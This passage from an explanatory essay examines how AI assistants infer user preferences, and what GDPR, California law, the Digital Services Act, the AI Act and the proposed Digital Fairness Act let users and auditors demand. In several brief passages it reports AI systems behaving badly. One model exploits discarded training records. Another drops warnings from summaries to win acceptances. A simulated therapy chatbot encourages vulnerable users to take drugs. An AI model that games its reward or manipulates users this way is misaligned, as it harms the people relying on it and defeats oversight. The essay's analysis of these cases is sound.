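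To test whether people notice mistakes, the developer could reverse one harmless entry in each profile. Users would have to agree to this beforehand, and knowing that some entries might be wrong would probably make them check more carefully, so the detection rate would be higher than in normal use. The developer could also see whether people who missed the error began to behave as the false entry described, as the participants in the face experiment did.

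Acceptances and satisfaction can't measure success, because the assistant may be influencing both. Instead, a few weeks after the trial, users could compare unlabelled drafts of old emails, written without using any profile, and say which they would send. Colleagues who didn't know which group each user was in could check that user's sent emails for missing information.

Suppose users without a display choose the length their assistant favours 70% of the time, and the developer hopes the display will reduce this to 60%. The trial would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if each person made one choice, and fewer if each made several. If the display left the figure at 70% but users reported more trust in the assistant, the developer would have a reason to withdraw the display.

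## What law requires and products show about inferred preferences

If a trial of the display went badly, the developer would have a reason to withdraw it, but users could not make the developer do so or even publish the result. Lai and colleagues nevertheless expect showing people their revealed preferences to make a system accountable. Accountability, on a definition close to that of the political scientist Mark Bovens, means that someone can demand an explanation from whoever is responsible, judge it, and impose a consequence.

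### What an auditor would need besides the display

If the display shows the manager that her profile lists a preference for short summaries, she can judge whether that is true and perhaps correct it. But the display doesn't oblige anyone to answer her questions, and the only consequence she can impose is to stop using the assistant, if her employer lets her. Zhao and Xu recommend tools for reviewing, challenging and overriding decisions that seem biased. These would let her change her own drafts, but not what the shared model has learned from everyone else.

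An auditor or regulator examining the shared model would have to start with the signals the company logged. For the email assistant, they would need to find out whether the company counts an acceptance when the manager clicks or only when she sends the draft, whether the log includes her pauses, and which records the company discards. Discarded records matter because a model can exploit their absence, as Composer did when Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls.

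The auditor would also need the formula that turned the signals into rewards. Meta trained two test chatbots on the same heart reactions, but the one trained with more weight on them became less helpful.

Neither record shows what happened to the users. To find out, the company would have to run a randomised trial of different versions, like the one proposed for the display. An outsider can get the results only with the company's agreement or a legal power to demand them.

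### Access and explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred profiles. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their "personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour". An assistant that works out from the manager's clicks that she likes short summaries is therefore profiling her, and the result is personal data.

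Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people, without being asked, how they use personal data. Article 13 applies to data that a company collects from the person, such as the manager's clicks. Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere, including data the company generates itself, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The manager might learn from these notices that the assistant infers writing preferences, but not what it has inferred about her.

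To learn that, she could use Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their data. She could ask for the profile entry and the acceptances, edits and response times behind it, as long as the log links them to her. If her employer decides how the assistant uses her data, she would send the request to the employer instead of the developer.

Whether she could also demand an explanation depends largely on Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained that phrase in the case of an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good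 credit standing, and the firm told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

The Court held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the firm had given the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she could also obtain the phone company's version and an explanation of the difference.

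An equivalent explanation for the manager might be that she sent 31 of 40 short drafts, and that the assistant would offer her long ones if she had sent only 20. She probably can't demand this explanation, because a short draft has no legal effect on her and she decides whether to send it. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, so the duty could extend to other decisions, but the Court's ruling concerned only Article 22 decisions.

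Her position would change if someone used the profile to judge her. For example, her employer might use the assistant's records to score staff on how heavily they rely on AI, then automatically end the contracts of those with the worst scores. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court counted a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract (law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). By the same reasoning, the manager could probably demand an explanation of her score and contest the result.

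CK's case also shows how little one person can check alone. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought verifying the firm's explanation would require a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not give her an automatic right to other people's data. If a company believes an explanation would reveal such data or a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law can't have a general rule denying access just because a trade secret is involved.

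In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 and letting companies refuse access requests that they consider abusive. These changes could limit what the manager can obtain.

### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can obtain these inferences on request, even if the business generated them internally. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm that produced the inferences.

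A manager in California could therefore obtain the entry "prefers short summaries" from any company large enough for the Act to cover. Getting the entry deleted might be harder, because the right to deletion applies to information that a business collected from the person, which arguably excludes its own inferences. The right to correction is broader and applies to inaccurate information the business holds about her. But if she did accept most of the short drafts, she and the company may disagree about whether the inference is inaccurate.

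### The Digital Services Act and private drafts

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that neither article creates a general right to reset a feed.

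These rules apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that distribute information to the public at their users' request, whereas the email assistant writes private drafts. In January 2026, for example, the Commission designated WhatsApp Channels, which people use to broadcast updates, as a very large platform, according to Taylor Wessing's *CMA publishes guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The designation does not cover WhatsApp's private messages. If the rules did apply to the assistant, its developer would have to explain that the length of a draft depends mainly on past acceptances, and a very large provider would also have to offer drafts that ignore them.

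A chat assistant that searches the web is a closer case, because it does some of what a search engine does. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the strictest rules can apply. Even if such an assistant were designated under those rules, Article 38 would apply to how it selects and ranks sources, not to how it words an email.

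Article 40 of the Act also lets the Commission require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, which is the kind of power an auditor of the email assistant would need. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act, partly because its infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission suggested TikTok change the design or face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok rejected the findings and promised to challenge them.

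This comes much closer to accountability than a profile page does, because the finding concerned what the design does to users in general.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does apply to assistants. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these conditions are all met:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
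- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the harm is significant.

The distortion can be the technique's objective or merely its effect. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Disclosure is not an automatic defence, because the Act's recitals mention techniques that people know about but cannot resist. In this respect, the Act is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to definitions that require secrecy.

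Suppose the email assistant has learned to leave warnings out of its summaries because the manager accepts more summaries that way. A regulator could argue that this is deceptive and impairs her decision to send the summary. But if the usual result is an awkward question from her director, the harm is probably not significant enough. The case would be stronger if she had asked for a summary of a pension offer and lost much of her savings by accepting it. The regulator would still have to show that she would have decided differently if she had seen the warning, and the best evidence would be a randomised comparison that only the developer can easily run.

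Article 5 would not give the manager a right to see her profile or the assistant's reward. She could complain to a national authority, which can investigate and impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 would be much easier to enforce against a therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, as the simulated one did, than against her assistant.

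### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, 2026, could prohibit a practice even if it caused no significant harm. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules on deceptive interfaces, personalisation and addictive design. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

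The proposal protects consumers, so it would probably not help the manager at work, where she acts in a professional capacity. It could help her with an assistant she uses at home.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, describes AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

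Companies would mainly have to give users an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to be able to opt in. Like a profile page, an off switch protects only those who find and use it.

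Article 26 covers assistants that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a consumer would choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of that choice. Dolejš points out in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the rules would apply even to an assistant whose user approves every purchase.

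If the manager's home assistant booked her a train, its provider would therefore have to disclose any commission from the ticket seller. It would probably not have to disclose that it trains the assistant to increase how many bookings she accepts, because that incentive involves no particular seller. The confirmation would also protect her only if she read it, and the testers of Anthropic's coding agent read such requests less and less as they accumulated.

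### What chat assistants and coding tools show

Companies already have pages that show users some of what their assistants remember. For the manager, it matters whether such a page shows only what she told the assistant or also what it inferred, and whether it includes what the company uses for training.

When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it gave users a list of saved memories, which they could delete one by one. ChatGPT had saved some of these at users' request and others automatically. It could also draw on past chats, but users could only turn this feature on or off. The following month, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the information it had received about him. This included a section on his preferred style of response, with confidence levels, and statistics about his past messages. This inferred profile did not appear in the list of saved memories.

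When Anthropic introduced memory for Claude later in 2025, Claude wrote a summary of what it had learned from past chats, and users could read and edit it. Google let Gemini users write down facts and instructions for it to remember. From August 2025, Gemini could also learn from past chats unless users turned this off. Claude's summary gave users the most to check, although a summary can leave out details that affect an answer.

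All three companies kept the choice about training separate from these memory controls. Deleting a memory did not withdraw the original conversation from training, and a user who opted out of training could still have a detailed profile.

The notices from GitHub and Cursor focus on training instead. An auditor would want to know how much reward the model receives when a programmer accepts a suggestion and whether training has changed how programmers work, but neither notice includes this information.

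Facebook has begun to let people describe their interests in their own words, through controls Meta announced on October 13, 2026. According to Trattner, recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines these descriptions with the signals it already has.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and later opens a related article, should the feed follow the instruction or the click?

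Suppose a recommender subtracts 10 from a topic's score when a user asks not to see it, and adds 1 whenever she opens an article about it. If the score starts at zero, it will be positive again after eleven articles, although she never withdrew her request. If the system treated the request as a rule, the topic would stay out of her recommendations until she withdrew it.

Trattner notes that TikTok's topic controls reduce a subject without eliminating it, and that Instagram starts learning from behaviour again after a reset. He argues that a request to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated duration, while "show less" could remain adaptable. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

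The email assistant faces the same conflict if the manager tells it to stop shortening her summaries, then accepts twelve short ones in a busy fortnight. She may have changed her mind or been too busy to ask for longer ones. If the assistant had treated her instruction as one signal among many, it might have kept offering short summaries, and so helped to produce the behaviour that then outweighed her instruction. Following an old instruction forever could irritate her too, so the assistant could keep to it and ask whether she still wants it.

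If the manager has the entry erased, the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't clearly prevent the assistant from inferring the same preference again from emails it may lawfully keep. She could object to the profiling itself under Article 21, which should have a more lasting effect. But that right applies only when the company relies on certain legal grounds, such as its legitimate interests, and the company can continue profiling her if it shows compelling reasons.

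Trattner proposes testing whether excluded topics return before the agreed date. For the email assistant, an auditor could use test accounts to reject the entry "prefers short summaries" and then accept short drafts for a month. If the entry came back, or the drafts became shorter without it, the auditor would know that later behaviour had overridden the correction.
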